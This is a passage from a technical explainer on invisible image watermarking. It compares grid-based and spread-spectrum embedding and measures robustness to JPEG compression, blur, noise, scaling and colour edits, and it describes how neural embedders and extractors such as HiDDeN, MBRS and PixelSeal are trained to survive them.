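| 40 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 29 | 1 (wrong) |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 58 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 105 | 1 | 87 | 0 (wrong) |

If the errors were spread evenly between −14.5 and 14.5, about 31% of the bits would be wrong. The method therefore goes from no errors to many within a small range of JPEG settings. To avoid errors, the grid spacing must be more than twice the largest expected step, but doubling the spacing lowers PSNR by six decibels.

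In practice, the embedder usually shifts both grids by a secret random amount for each coefficient. *Multiple Watermarking Algorithm Based on Spread Transform Dither Modulation* (2016) gives the rule as

marked value = Q(x + d) − d

where Q rounds to the nearest multiple of the spacing, and the shift d for a 1 differs by half the spacing from the shift for a 0. The example above uses shifts of 0 and 20. Random shifts make the rounding less visible and also act as a key.

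Someone who knows a website's JPEG settings can match the embedding grids to its quantization steps. *Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023) describes a method in which a coefficient equal to an odd number of steps carries a 1 and an even number carries a 0. Recompressing the picture with the same steps should then change nothing, but the software first turns the coefficients back into pixels, limits them to the allowed range and rounds them to whole numbers. Both limiting and rounding can introduce errors, and *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (2024) includes both in its model of recompression. Rounding shifts a coefficient by only about 0.3, but cutting off values in a very bright or dark area can shift it much further.

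### Combining the two methods

Grid methods can also use averaging. In spread transform dither modulation, the embedder combines several coefficients, for example 16, into one number. It adds or subtracts each one according to a secret pattern, then divides the total by 4, the square root of 16. It moves the result to a point on one of the two grids and spreads the change evenly over the 16 coefficients.

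Because 16 coefficients share the change, the grid spacing can be 160 instead of 40 with the same average squared change to each coefficient. An error in the combined number must now exceed 40 to cause a misreading. Independent rounding errors from a step of 29 partly cancel, so their combined effect is typically only 8.4. The extractor would misread about two bits in a million, compared with 31% when each coefficient carries its own bit. However, the payload is one sixteenth as large.

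Ordinary spread spectrum does much worse with the same 16 coefficients and the same average squared change. If σ is 20, it misreads about one bit in 95 before compression and one in 60 afterwards, mostly because the picture's content interferes with the hidden data.

The MIT thesis *Design and analysis of digital watermarking, information embedding, and data hiding systems* proves that grids achieve a better trade-off between payload, visible change and robustness than spread spectrum does. This is especially true with a refinement called distortion compensation, which uses a wider grid but moves each coefficient only part of the way to the chosen point. The proof depends on a model of how edits change the coefficients, and some common edits do more than add small errors. A change of contrast, for example, multiplies every coefficient and can move large ones onto the wrong grid.

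### Blur, noise and downscaling

Blur reduces each wave pattern by a factor that depends on its wavelength. For a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels, the remaining share of a wave w pixels long is

exp(−2π²s² / w²)

With s = 1, the shares are:

| Wavelength in pixels | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share left after the blur | 93% | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |

This blur leaves a watermark in coarse patterns almost intact but nearly erases one in the finest texture. Spread spectrum survives well if it uses only coarse coefficients, because blur weakens the picture's content and the watermark in the same proportion. Grid-based watermarks are more fragile because blur changes large coefficients by more than small ones. At a wavelength of 16 pixels, a stored value of 60 falls to about 56 and still reads correctly, but 200 falls to 185 and is misread because the nearest grid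 value is now 180, which belongs to the other grid.

The strength of a blur depends on both its standard deviation and the size of the window of neighbouring pixels that the software averages, because a small window cuts off most of a wide blur. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that raising the standard deviation from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered the PSNR of the blurred picture by little more than one decibel with a 3 × 3 window, but by over four decibels with a 9 × 9 window.

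Noise affects coarse and fine patterns equally. If it shifts pixels by a typical 7.65 levels, or 3% of the full range, it shifts every coefficient by about the same amount. Moving the watermark to coarser patterns therefore doesn't help, but embedding it more strongly or averaging over more coefficients does. In the earlier examples, this noise would barely affect the spread-spectrum bit, which uses 256 coefficients, but a bit stored in a single coefficient on a grid with spacing 40 would be misread about 19% of the time.

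Downscaling acts like a blur that also discards the finest patterns. At half size, an 8 × 8 block becomes 4 × 4, so it can hold only 16 of the original 64 coefficients. Enlarging the picture to its original size doesn't recover the lost detail.

Bistroń and Piotrowski measured how well hidden data survives when the network has not been trained for any of these edits. The table gives bit accuracy on 1,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels, with each image divided into square blocks that hold one bit apiece.

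| Edit | 64 bits | 256 bits | 1,024 bits | 16,384 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging to 150% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noise, 3% of the range | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Noise, 6% of the range | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| JPEG quality 75 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrinking to 70% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Blur, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

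As the payload grows, each bit gets a smaller area of the image, and accuracy after noise and JPEG compression falls. Bistroń and Piotrowski give an explanation much like the spread-spectrum formula, in which accuracy depends on the total signal behind each bit (its amplitude multiplied by its area).

More surprisingly, blur reduced accuracy to chance even with 64 bits, where each block is 32 pixels wide, with room for coarse patterns that this blur would barely affect. The extractor must therefore have relied on fine texture. Some coarser trace did remain, since the extractor read 93% of the bits even from pictures with a stronger blur after the team retrained it.

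Lost texture seems to explain the failure after shrinking to 70% better than displaced blocks do, although Bistroń and Piotrowski list shrinking among the edits that displace the blocks. The shrunken pictures had a PSNR of 29 decibels against the marked ones, close to the 27 decibels of the blurred pictures, while crops and rotations gave 15 or less.

### What current systems achieve after compression

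Early learned systems had trouble with JPEG compression even when their training included it. In 2020, Plata and Syga recovered 83% of a 32-bit payload after compression at quality 50, compared with 67% for HiDDeN, a pioneering 2018 system. Their watermark was fairly strong, with a PSNR of about 30 decibels in the brightness channel. The four recent systems that Tang and Bharati tested all exceeded 99% at the same nominal quality.

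The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues compares old and new methods on the same 85 pictures. Its two classical schemes, DWT-DCT and DWT-DCT-SVD, come from an open-source library and carry 64 bits. Both apply a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into a smaller, coarse version and several layers of detail, and then a cosine transform. The second also uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a block of numbers into a few basic patterns, each with a strength.

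After JPEG compression at quality 75, DWT-DCT had a bit accuracy of 0.518, barely above guessing, and recovered none of the 85 payloads exactly. DWT-DCT-SVD reached 0.974 and recovered 58% of them. The two had almost the same PSNR, 39.3 and 39.1 decibels, so the amount of change to the picture doesn't explain the difference. DWT-DCT-SVD probably did better because it hides data in the strength of each block's main pattern, which depends on many coefficients, so rounding errors partly cancel. DWT-DCT's failure also shows that hiding data with the same transform JPEG uses isn't enough to survive compression. The library's documentation warns that decoding may fail even on unmodified pictures.

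Most learned systems did better at default strength. TrustMark's four versions scored between 0.990 and 0.999, PixelSeal 0.998, Video Seal 0.997 and WAM 0.994. The exceptions were ChunkySeal, which hides 1,024 bits and scored 0.934, and InvisMark, which scored 0.919. The six fixed bits in InvisMark's payload explain only part of its shortfall. If half of them count as errors on average, the other 94 bits were still only about 95% correct.

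PixelSeal's advantage over the classical schemes is larger than these scores suggest. At strength 0.15, its bit accuracy was 0.988, against 0.974 for DWT-DCT-SVD, and it carried four times the payload. Its PSNR was also nine decibels higher, which means its changes to the pixels were about a third as large.

The benchmark also included JPEG compression at qualities 90, 60 and 50, WebP at 80 and 60, reductions to 75% and 50% of the original size, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1. WebP is a newer format whose lossy mode comes from video compression and, like JPEG, rounds the coefficients of small blocks. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that all 18 qualifying configurations, including DWT-DCT-SVD, survived these edits.

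TrustMark-Q's exact recovery rate averaged 0.852. If it recovered no payloads after the two tighter crops, it must have recovered over 99% across the other 12 edits, nine of which are compression, downscaling or blur. None of these tests was very harsh. The blur was mild, and the benchmark's watermark ranking did not include images reduced to a quarter of their size or saved at JPEG quality 30.

### PixelSeal's narrow working range

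Kazempourradi and colleagues ran PixelSeal at five watermark strengths. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the payload quickly became unreadable as the watermark got fainter.

| Strength | PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy, all pictures | Bit accuracy, worst collection | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 0.907 | 0.863 | 2.4% |
| 0.125 | 49.8 | 0.965 | 0.936 | 10.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 31.8% |
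| 0.2 (default) | 45.9 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 87.1% |

Raising the watermark's strength from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the share of wrong bits from 9.3% to 0.2% and lowers PSNR by 5.7 decibels. Doubling the strength again lowers PSNR by about as much but cuts the share of wrong bits by only another 0.1 percentage points. The useful strengths therefore lie in a narrow range, since a weaker watermark leaves too many bits wrong and a stronger one is more visible for little gain in accuracy.

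The benchmark ranks 0.15 highest, which meets its limit of 0.95 and is hard to see. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise moving towards 0.2 if heavier compression is likely. The news agency would have another reason to do so, because it must recover every bit of an unknown number.

Embedding data too strongly can even make it harder to read. In the benchmark's video tests, Video Seal with an embedding strength of 0.4 read every bit after standard compression, but with a strength of 1.1 it read only 95.4%. Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that the codec damages such a strong pattern and that the extractor was not trained on patterns that strong. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that the range of usable strengths also shrinks as the payload grows. Of the six strengths they tried, three kept errors on unedited pictures below 0.1% with 64 bits, but only one did with 16,384 bits.

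### Why small pictures fare worse

Most learned systems scored lowest on the Kodak photographs, the smallest in the benchmark. At strength 0.125, PixelSeal passed the 0.95 limit over all pictures but scored only 0.936 on Kodak. ChunkySeal, which hides four times as many bits, scored 0.789 on Kodak.

Kazempourradi and colleagues say the cause is the smaller number of pixels per bit. PixelSeal has 1,536 pixels per bit on a Kodak photograph and about 10,400 on a 2,000 × 1,333 picture. If the errors in different pixels were independent, the clarity of each bit would grow with the square root of the number of pixels, so the larger picture's bits would stand out about 2.6 times as clearly.

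PixelSeal also stretches its 256 × 256 watermark to fit the picture, so the pattern is coarser on larger pictures. On a Kodak photograph, one JPEG block covers about 11 pixels of the original watermark, so the pattern varies within the block and partly changes coefficients that JPEG rounds in large steps. On the larger picture, a block covers fewer than two, so the watermark is nearly flat within it and mostly changes the coefficients for the coarsest detail, which JPEG stores most precisely.

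A large original loses these advantages when someone posts a small copy. If the agency publishes the harbour image at 2,000 pixels wide and a website shrinks it to 768 before compressing it, each hidden bit has about as few pixels as in a Kodak photograph. The agency should choose the embedding strength by testing the smallest copies it hopes to trace.

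## Training networks to survive simulated edits

In classical methods, an engineer decides which coefficients carry the hidden data and how much to change them. Most newer systems instead train two neural networks together, one to embed the data and one to extract it. The training program edits each picture between embedding and extraction, so training determines where the watermark goes.

### The training loop

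Each training step runs as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and draws a random payload for each.
2. The embedder adds the payloads to the photographs.
3. The program picks an edit at random, such as a crop or a blur, and applies it to the marked pictures.
4. The extractor reads the edited pictures and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each bit.
5. The program measures how wrong the bits are and how visible the watermark is, then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the two.

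Without step 3, the networks could learn to hide data in any pattern the extractor can read, including the fine texture that compression discards first. *ReDMark* (2018), an early system, applies only one type of edit in each training step, as do many later systems.

The usual message loss is the binary cross-entropy:

message loss = −(1/n) Σ [mₖ log m̃ₖ + (1 − mₖ) log(1 − m̃ₖ)]

Here n is the payload length, mₖ is the true value of bit k, and m̃ₖ is the extractor's output for it. If the bit is 1, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, an output of 0.5, which favors neither value, adds 0.69, and an output of 0.1, which strongly favors 0, adds 2.3.

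The simplest visibility loss is the mean squared error between the original and the marked picture. It conflicts with the message loss, because a stronger watermark is easier to read but changes the picture more, so the result depends on how much weight each loss gets. In *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) added a second visibility loss to their system. PSNR rose from 38 to 43 decibels, but bit accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 50 fell from 81% to 61%. Adding a second message loss raised accuracy to 98.5% and lowered PSNR to 37 decibels.

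To adjust the networks, the program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of their weights would affect the total loss. The calculation runs backwards from the loss through the extractor, the edit and the embedder. If it can't get through the edit, the program can't use the extractor's reading errors to work out how to improve the embedder.

### HiDDeN

Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, introduced the first watermarking system trained in this way from end to end. It hides 30 bits in a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The embedder and extractor minimise

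(1/n) Σ (mₖ − m̃ₖ)² + 0.7 × MSE + 0.001 × log(1 − A)

where A is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a marked picture is unmarked. The last term falls as the embedder gets better at fooling the discriminator.

Networks trained without edits did no better than guessing after a crop or JPEG compression. Zhu and colleagues trained an embedder and extractor on crops that kept only 3.5% of the area, a square of about 24 × 24 pixels. This pair read at least 95% of the bits when a tenth of the area remained. The design helps because the embedder receives a copy of the whole payload at every pixel and the extractor averages over the whole picture, so any piece can contribute to every bit.

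Training with simulated JPEG compression raised bit accuracy after real JPEG compression at quality 50 from 50% to 85%. It also made the watermark much more visible, with PSNR in the brightness channel falling from 44.6 to 30.1 decibels.

These results came from networks each trained on a single edit. For a version trained on all the edits, *MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) lists a bit accuracy of 88% after the 3.5% crop and 63% after JPEG compression at quality 50. At 88%, about 2% of 30-bit payloads would survive intact if errors were independent. Digimarc, a commercial product, handled blur and compression better than HiDDeN, but it could not read the hidden data in any of ten pictures cropped to a tenth of their area.

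### Getting a gradient through JPEG

JPEG blocks the gradient because it rounds coefficients. In the earlier 8 × 8 block, a coefficient of −22.6 with a step of 12 became −24, and it would still become −24 if the embedder changed it to −22.5. Small changes in the watermark therefore do not change the extractor's input, so the gradient of the message loss is zero. Only the visibility loss still trains the embedder, and it pushes the embedder towards a blank watermark.

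Designers can replace JPEG during training with a smoother imitation. HiDDeN's JPEG-Mask keeps 25 coarse brightness coefficients in each block and nine in each colour channel, and sets the rest to zero. JPEG-Drop deletes coefficients at random, most often those that JPEG rounds in large steps. *ReDMark* approximates the rounding function itself. Jia and colleagues tested another approximation, which measures each coefficient in rounding steps and cubes those smaller than 0.5, so 0.3 becomes 0.027. It leaves larger coefficients unchanged.

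However, the networks can adapt to the simulation and fail on real JPEG. JPEG-Mask leaves a coarse coefficient of −1.0 unchanged, so the embedder can hide data there almost invisibly, but real JPEG with a step of 11 rounds the coefficient to zero. When Jia and colleagues trained their own networks with JPEG-Mask alone, 38% of the bits were wrong after real compression at quality 50. HiDDeN had only 15% wrong, but its watermark was far more visible, at about 30 decibels compared with 40.

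For each training batch, the MBRS system chooses at random between real JPEG compression, a simulated version called JPEG-Mask, and no edit. The real JPEG batches train the extractor on actual compression damage, and the other batches provide a gradient for the embedder. During a real JPEG batch, the embedder still moves partly in its previous direction because the training program averages gradients over recent steps. At the same PSNR of about 40 decibels, the error rate at JPEG quality 50 fell to 0.08%.

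Jia and colleagues also removed parts of the training mixture to see which ones mattered. At a PSNR of about 38 decibels, the full mixture gave 0.004% wrong bits. The error rose to 36% without real JPEG but only to 0.008% without the imitation, even though the embedder then received no gradient through any form of compression. The embedder probably learned indirectly, by training alongside an extractor that had adapted to real JPEG. When the team instead trained the embedder first, froze it and then trained only the extractor on real JPEG, about a third of the bits were wrong.

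The straight-through estimator avoids the need for an imitation. It applies real JPEG to the picture but ignores the compression when computing the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, and Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Data Hiding Against (JPEG) Compression*, applied the same principle to watermarking. The extractor receives

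edited picture = marked picture + nograd(T(marked picture) − marked picture)

where T is the real edit and "nograd" makes the program treat the bracket as a constant. The two copies of the marked picture cancel, so the extractor reads the true JPEG output. For the gradient, however, the edit counts as fixed noise added to the picture, and the gradient passes through unchanged.

This gradient is only an approximation. If the embedder moves a coefficient from −1.0 to −1.5, JPEG still rounds it to zero, but the gradient is computed as if the change had survived. This can still lead to a good result because the reading error remains, so further updates keep pushing the coefficient until it passes −5.5 and JPEG rounds it to −11, a full quantization step.

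Zhang and colleagues compared the estimator with several simulations of JPEG compression, hiding 30 bits in each 128 × 128 image. The table shows the share of bits that were wrong after real JPEG compression.

| Used in training | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-Drop | 46.1% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| JPEG-Mask | 18.6% | 32.8% | 46.2% |
| Smooth rounding | 13.8% | 15.9% | 35.7% |
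| Straight-through | 12.0% | 12.6% | 31.2% |

The estimator's lead over smooth rounding is small, and the comparison doesn't include the PSNR of each version, so differences in how visible the hidden data is could explain part of it. The estimator's main advantage is that it works with any edit a program can run. Zhang and colleagues used it unchanged for WebP, JPEG 2000 and two video formats.

### PixelSeal's training method

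PixelSeal (December 2025) uses the straight-through estimator for JPEG but changes much of the rest of the training to make it more reliable. *Pixel Seal* reports that runs with different random starting weights can give very different results.

The method drops the squared-error loss and relies on a discriminator to keep the watermark invisible. The discriminator gives each picture a score D and learns to score originals above 1 and marked pictures below −1, by minimising

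½ [max(0, 1 − D(original)) + max(0, 1 + D(marked))]

The embedder minimises

message loss − 0.1 × D(marked)

A discriminator, unlike squared error, can learn which changes look unnatural. To make the watermark fainter, designers can give the discriminator an exaggerated version of the marked image, original + β × (marked − original), with β greater than 1.

A marked picture can look natural and still differ noticeably from the original, which would bother a professional photographer. PixelSeal therefore reduces the signal wherever the eye would notice it:

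marked image = original + strength × visibility map × signal

The map comes from a fixed formula. It is high along edges, which hide changes well, and low in smooth areas.

Training has three stages. The first uses only the message loss and a strength of 1.0, which makes the watermark plainly visible and easy to learn. When bit accuracy stops improving, the second stage adds the discriminator and lowers the strength to 0.2:

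strength = 0.2 + 0.8 × cos(πφ / 2)

Here φ rises from 0 to 1 during the stage. The strength falls slowly at first and is still 0.77 at the halfway point. The third stage fine-tunes the networks at the final strength.

PixelSeal also trains at sizes closer to those of real pictures, up to 768 pixels on a side. Earlier systems typically trained only on small pictures and didn't enlarge the watermark until they were in use. During training, PixelSeal enlarges the watermark, applies the visibility map and the edits at full size, and then shrinks the picture for the extractor.

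### What PixelSeal's ablations show

The designers retrained PixelSeal with parts of the method removed and tested each version on 100 photographs. The combined edit consists of darkening, cropping and JPEG compression. A visibility score of 1 means that a model trained on people's ratings predicts that 75% of viewers would notice the difference from the original.

| Version | Bit accuracy, compression | Bit accuracy, geometric edits | Bit accuracy, combined edit | PSNR (dB) | Visibility score |
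|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 47.0 | 0.44 |
| Squared-error loss added, weight 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 47.1 | 0.41 |
| No discriminator | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 44.9 | 0.96 |
| No visibility map | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 43.1 | 1.34 |
| Trained at 256 × 256 only | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 46.8 | 0.45 |

Removing the discriminator or the visibility map made the watermark much more visible and only slightly more robust. Training at a realistic size improved robustness the most, raising bit accuracy after the combined edit from 0.68 to 0.94 without making the watermark more visible.

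The case against squared error is weaker. Adding a small amount slightly improved the visibility score but lowered accuracy on the combined edit by three points. At a weight of 1.0, the networks learned nothing and bit accuracy stayed at 0.50. The same happened when the designers used the final strength or the discriminator from the start. The loss and the schedule therefore seem to help mainly by keeping training from failing.

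### Edits left out of training

A real picture may undergo edits that the designers never simulated, or familiar ones at a different severity. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of severity by training one version of MBRS with real JPEG at quality 50 and another at quality 10, which is harsher compression. The harsher training reduced the share of wrong bits from 26% to 15% when the test pictures were compressed at quality 10, but raised it from 0.03% to 0.19% at quality 50, the mild compression that most pictures undergo.

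Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-FC*, trained five published designs on two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, then tested them on eight edits of entirely different kinds. All five hid 64 bits in 128 × 128 pictures. After JPEG compression at quality 50, bit accuracy was above 99% for StegaStamp and FIN, but only 60% for MBRS. FIN had a slightly higher PSNR than MBRS, so a stronger watermark doesn't explain its higher accuracy.

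Training on blur can plausibly prepare a system for JPEG, since both remove fine texture, but whether it does clearly depends on the system's design. The ranking of the systems also changes with the edit. After a threefold increase in colour saturation, StegaStamp read only 62% of the bits, while the other four systems read more than 99%.

The same team proposed a way to prepare networks for unfamiliar edits. At each step, the program sets aside one edit from its list, makes a trial update using the others, and tests the result on the edit it set aside. The final update uses both results. The method raised MBRS's accuracy after JPEG compression from 60% to 74%, but the average gain across all unfamiliar edits was only 2.4 percentage points. The team concluded that no training strategy alone can make a network fully resistant to completely unfamiliar edits.

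Another approach uses a separate network to generate edits that the extractor handles poorly. The survey *Data Hiding with Deep Learning* (2021) reports that a system trained this way, the Distortion Agnostic model, beat HiDDeN on changes of saturation, hue and size that were not used in training. It did not beat versions of HiDDeN trained for a single edit and tested on that edit.

A larger extractor may even do worse on edits it wasn't trained on. In *Adversarial Shallow Watermarking*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of HiDDeN with extractors of different depths, adding noise only to a fixed set of pixels. Deeper extractors made fewer errors when the test noise affected those same pixels, but more when it affected the others. The researchers' explanation is that each layer can amplify small changes in the picture, and training suppresses this only for the changes it includes.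 They tested one old design with an artificial kind of noise, so the experiment doesn't show that large modern extractors have the same problem.

Training a network on an edit doesn't guarantee that the hidden data will survive it. Jia and colleagues trained one version of MBRS on severe crops, but it still got 46% of the bits wrong after a crop to 3.5% of the area. Its embedder wrote each bit into a small region, so the crop removed most of the bits. The error rate fell to 4% after the team added a layer that spread every bit over the whole picture and reduced the payload from 64 to 30 bits.

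### Three limits that training the extractor does not remove

Bistroń and Piotrowski examined the limits of designs that, like the original MBRS, give each bit its own part of the picture. Their results for 256 × 256 pictures, given earlier, came from networks trained only on unedited pictures. To test whether further training would help, they froze the 64-bit embedder and retrained copies of its extractor on various edits.

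The first limit is that edits can move a hidden bit away from the place the extractor reads. The table shows the share of wrong bits before any retraining.

| | 64 bits | 256 bits | 1,024 bits | 16,384 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block width in pixels | 32 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Rotation by 10° | 22% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Crop to 80% of the area | 18% | 37% | 46% | 50% |

Small rotations do less damage than large ones because they move the picture's contents less. Turning the picture by 5° moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 11 pixels, well under half the width of a 32-pixel block, and the 64-bit extractor misread only 2.1% of the bits after that turn. A 10° turn moves the same point by 22 pixels. A 30° turn moves it by 66 pixels, or about two blocks, and at that angle the extractor did no better than chance.

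Bistroń and Piotrowski retrained one extractor on rotations of up to 10°, along with shrinking and changes of perspective, but this barely helped. Its error rate fell from 2.1% to 1.8% at 5° of rotation, from 22.1% to 21.8% at 10°, and from 49.5% to 49.2% at 30°. They conclude that such a system needs synchronisation instead.

The second limit concerns compression. Three extractors were trained on blur and on changes in colour and brightness. One was also trained on H.264 video compression, and another on JPEG compression at qualities from 75 to 95. The table gives the share of wrong bits for these three and the original extractor.

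| Test edit | Original extractor | Colour and blur | Colour, blur and H.264 | Colour, blur and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 75 | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| H.264, light compression | 10.9% | 13.2% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Mild blur | 1.6% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Black and white specks on 5% of pixels | 40.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% | 44.7% |

Training on JPEG made the extractor worse at reading JPEG files. It also removed the extractor's ability to cope with specks, a side effect of the other training, which had not included them. Colour and blur training alone accounts for about four of the 11 percentage points lost on JPEG.

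Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that the frozen embedder never adapted to compression, so the information is already missing when the picture reaches the extractor. That can't fully explain the result. The original extractor still read 71% of the bits from the same JPEG files, so some information survived, and the retrained extractor used less of it. The experiment shows that this training procedure fails, but not how well the best possible extractor could do.

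The third limit is that the range of usable embedding strengths shrinks as the payload grows. With a 16,384-bit payload, increasing the strength by a quarter raised the error rate on unedited pictures from 0.06% to 2.7%, so a designer with a large payload can't simply turn up the strength to gain robustness. Bistroń and Piotrowski expect that training the extractor won't help, because the problem arises during embedding, but they did not test this by retraining an extractor at other strengths.

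### Which designs have these limits

According to Bistroń and Piotrowski, displacement affects any scheme that ties bits to positions, and the compression limit affects any scheme that trains its extractor separately from a frozen embedder. The narrow strength range affects schemes whose strength the operator can change after training. They measured one family of embedders at one picture size, so it is a prediction that these limits apply to other systems.

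Data hidden in small blocks can survive JPEG compression even when the payload is large. The system of Wu and colleagues also works block by block, but its embedder and extractor are trained together on simulated edits. It hides 32,768 bits in a 1,024 × 1,024 picture, one for every 32 pixels, and its extractor read 98.5% of them correctly after compression at quality 50. The untrained 1,024-bit version in the other study had twice as many pixels per bit and did no better than guessing. Most of Wu and colleagues' test pictures were enlargements with little fine texture to lose, which made their test somewhat easier. An accuracy of 98.5% also leaves about 490 wrong bits, so a usable message would need error correction.

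Freezing the embedder can also help later in training. Video Seal first trains both networks together on edited pictures, which teaches the embedder to produce a watermark that survives edits. It then freezes the embedder and continues training the extractor. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that this last phase improved its accuracy, including after H.264 compression.

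## Changes of brightness, contrast and colour

Changes of brightness, contrast and colour do not move pixels, so the extractor still reads from the right locations. Whether it recovers the bits correctly depends largely on how the scheme stores them and in which colour channel.

### What the edits do to a pixel

Each pixel of a colour picture has red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. The table gives the usual formula for each edit, where x is one of the three values.

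| Edit | New value |
|---|---|
| Brightness, by addition | x + b |
| Brightness, by scaling | a · x |
| Contrast | m + c · (x − m), where m is the picture's mean or mid-grey |
| Gamma | 255 · (x / 255)^γ |
| Saturation | grey + s · (x − grey) |
| Greyscale | grey |

Here "grey" is the pixel's own luminance, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so a hue shift is a rotation. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* expresses the angle as a fraction of a full turn, so values that pass 1 start again from 0. A phone-app filter usually combines several of these edits, such as a separate curve for each colour and a change in saturation.

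Papers use "brightness" to mean either multiplying pixel values or adding a constant to them. Kazempourradi and colleagues multiply pixel values by 0.8 and 1.2. Gesny and Giboulot list "brightness +0.2", which presumably adds a fifth of the full range, or 51 levels. The difference matters to schemes that hide data in the coefficients of 8 × 8 blocks. Adding a constant changes only the coefficient for the block's average and leaves the other 63 unchanged. Scaling multiplies all 64, and a contrast change multiplies those 63 by the contrast factor c.

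Gamma correction affects a watermark differently in dark and bright areas. With γ = 1.5, which darkens the picture, a faint watermark weakens to 75% of its original strength where pixel values are near 64 and strengthens to 130% where they are near 192.

An editor can undo any of these changes except greyscale conversion almost exactly, unless the change pushes pixel values past the limits of 0 and 255. Doubling the contrast around a mid-grey of 128, for example, turns every value up to 64 black and every value from 192 up white. Pixels within either range that differed by a few levels because of the watermark become identical, so no extractor can tell them apart.

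### Why correlation survives scaling and a fixed grid does not

A spread-spectrum extractor reads a bit from the sign of Σ sᵢyᵢ, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by their secret signs. Scaling every coefficient by the same positive factor can't change that sign. It does change the size of the sum, which matters to a detector that compares the sum with a fixed threshold. Such a detector can use the normalised correlation instead:

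Σ sᵢyᵢ / (√Σsᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

Multiplying every yᵢ by a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a, so the result stays the same. Subtracting the average from the values first also removes the effect of an added constant.

Quantisation index modulation rounds each coefficient to one of two grids, and the extractor uses the original grid positions to read the hidden bits. If the points in each grid are 40 apart, the value 200 might belong to the grid for 0 and 220 to the grid for 1. A 10% increase in contrast turns 200 into 220, so the extractor reads a 1 instead of a 0. The error can't be detected from the value itself, because 220 is exactly on a grid point.

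With this spacing, a coefficient can move by up to 10 without being misread, so a 10% change is safe for coefficients up to 100 and a 5% change is safe for those up to 200. Very large coefficients can move far enough to reach the correct grid again, as when 400 becomes 440, so their bits are close to random.

Scagliola (2010), in *Digital watermarking methods applied to non-additive channels*, simulated a 5% increase combined with some noise and found that about half the hidden bits were wrong. Viewers would hardly mind such an edit. A brightened test picture and one covered in random noise had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio, 10.5 and 11 decibels, but only the noisy one looked badly damaged.

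### Repairs for quantisation schemes

Rational dither modulation, which Pérez-González, Mosquera and colleagues (2005), in *Rational dither modulation*, introduced as a repair, lets the grid grow and shrink with the picture. The embedder divides each coefficient by the typical size r of the ones it has just marked, rounds the ratio to a grid, and multiplies by r again:

yₖ = r · Q(xₖ / r), for example with r = (|yₖ₋₁| + … + |yₖ₋L|) / L

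Q rounds to the grid for the bit, and L is the number of earlier coefficients in the average. The extractor computes r from the picture it receives and reads the bit from yₖ / r.

Suppose r is 50 and the grid spacing is 0.8, which corresponds to 40 in the original units. To store a 0 in a coefficient of 190, the embedder rounds the ratio 3.8 to 4.0 and writes 200. After a 10% increase in contrast, the coefficient is 220 and r is 55. The ratio is still 4.0, so the extractor reads a 0. Any other uniform scaling cancels in the same way.

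Noise disturbs r as well as the coefficient itself. A larger L averages out more of that disturbance, and Pérez-González and colleagues show that the error rate approaches that of ordinary quantisation without scaling as L grows. A smaller L is better when the scaling varies across the picture, as with a filter that darkens the corners. *Ensuring gain-invariance in high-rate data hiding* (2005), the conference version, bases part of its analysis on a signal whose statistics stay the same throughout, unlike those of a harbour photograph, where smooth sky borders choppy water.

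Scagliola reviews several other repairs:

- The embedder can treat two coefficients as the coordinates of a point and store the bit in the point's angle. Scaling moves the point towards or away from the origin but keeps the angle. This version stores one bit for every two coefficients.
- It can round the logarithm of the ratio between a coefficient and the previous marked one. Large coefficients then change more than small ones, which suits the eye.
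- It can take the grid spacing from a model of human vision that scales with the picture.
- It can reserve some coefficients for a known reference signal, from which the extractor estimates the scaling. This takes up part of the payload.

In simulations that used random numbers instead of pictures, rational dither modulation with L = 100 withstood noise better than the angle and logarithm methods.

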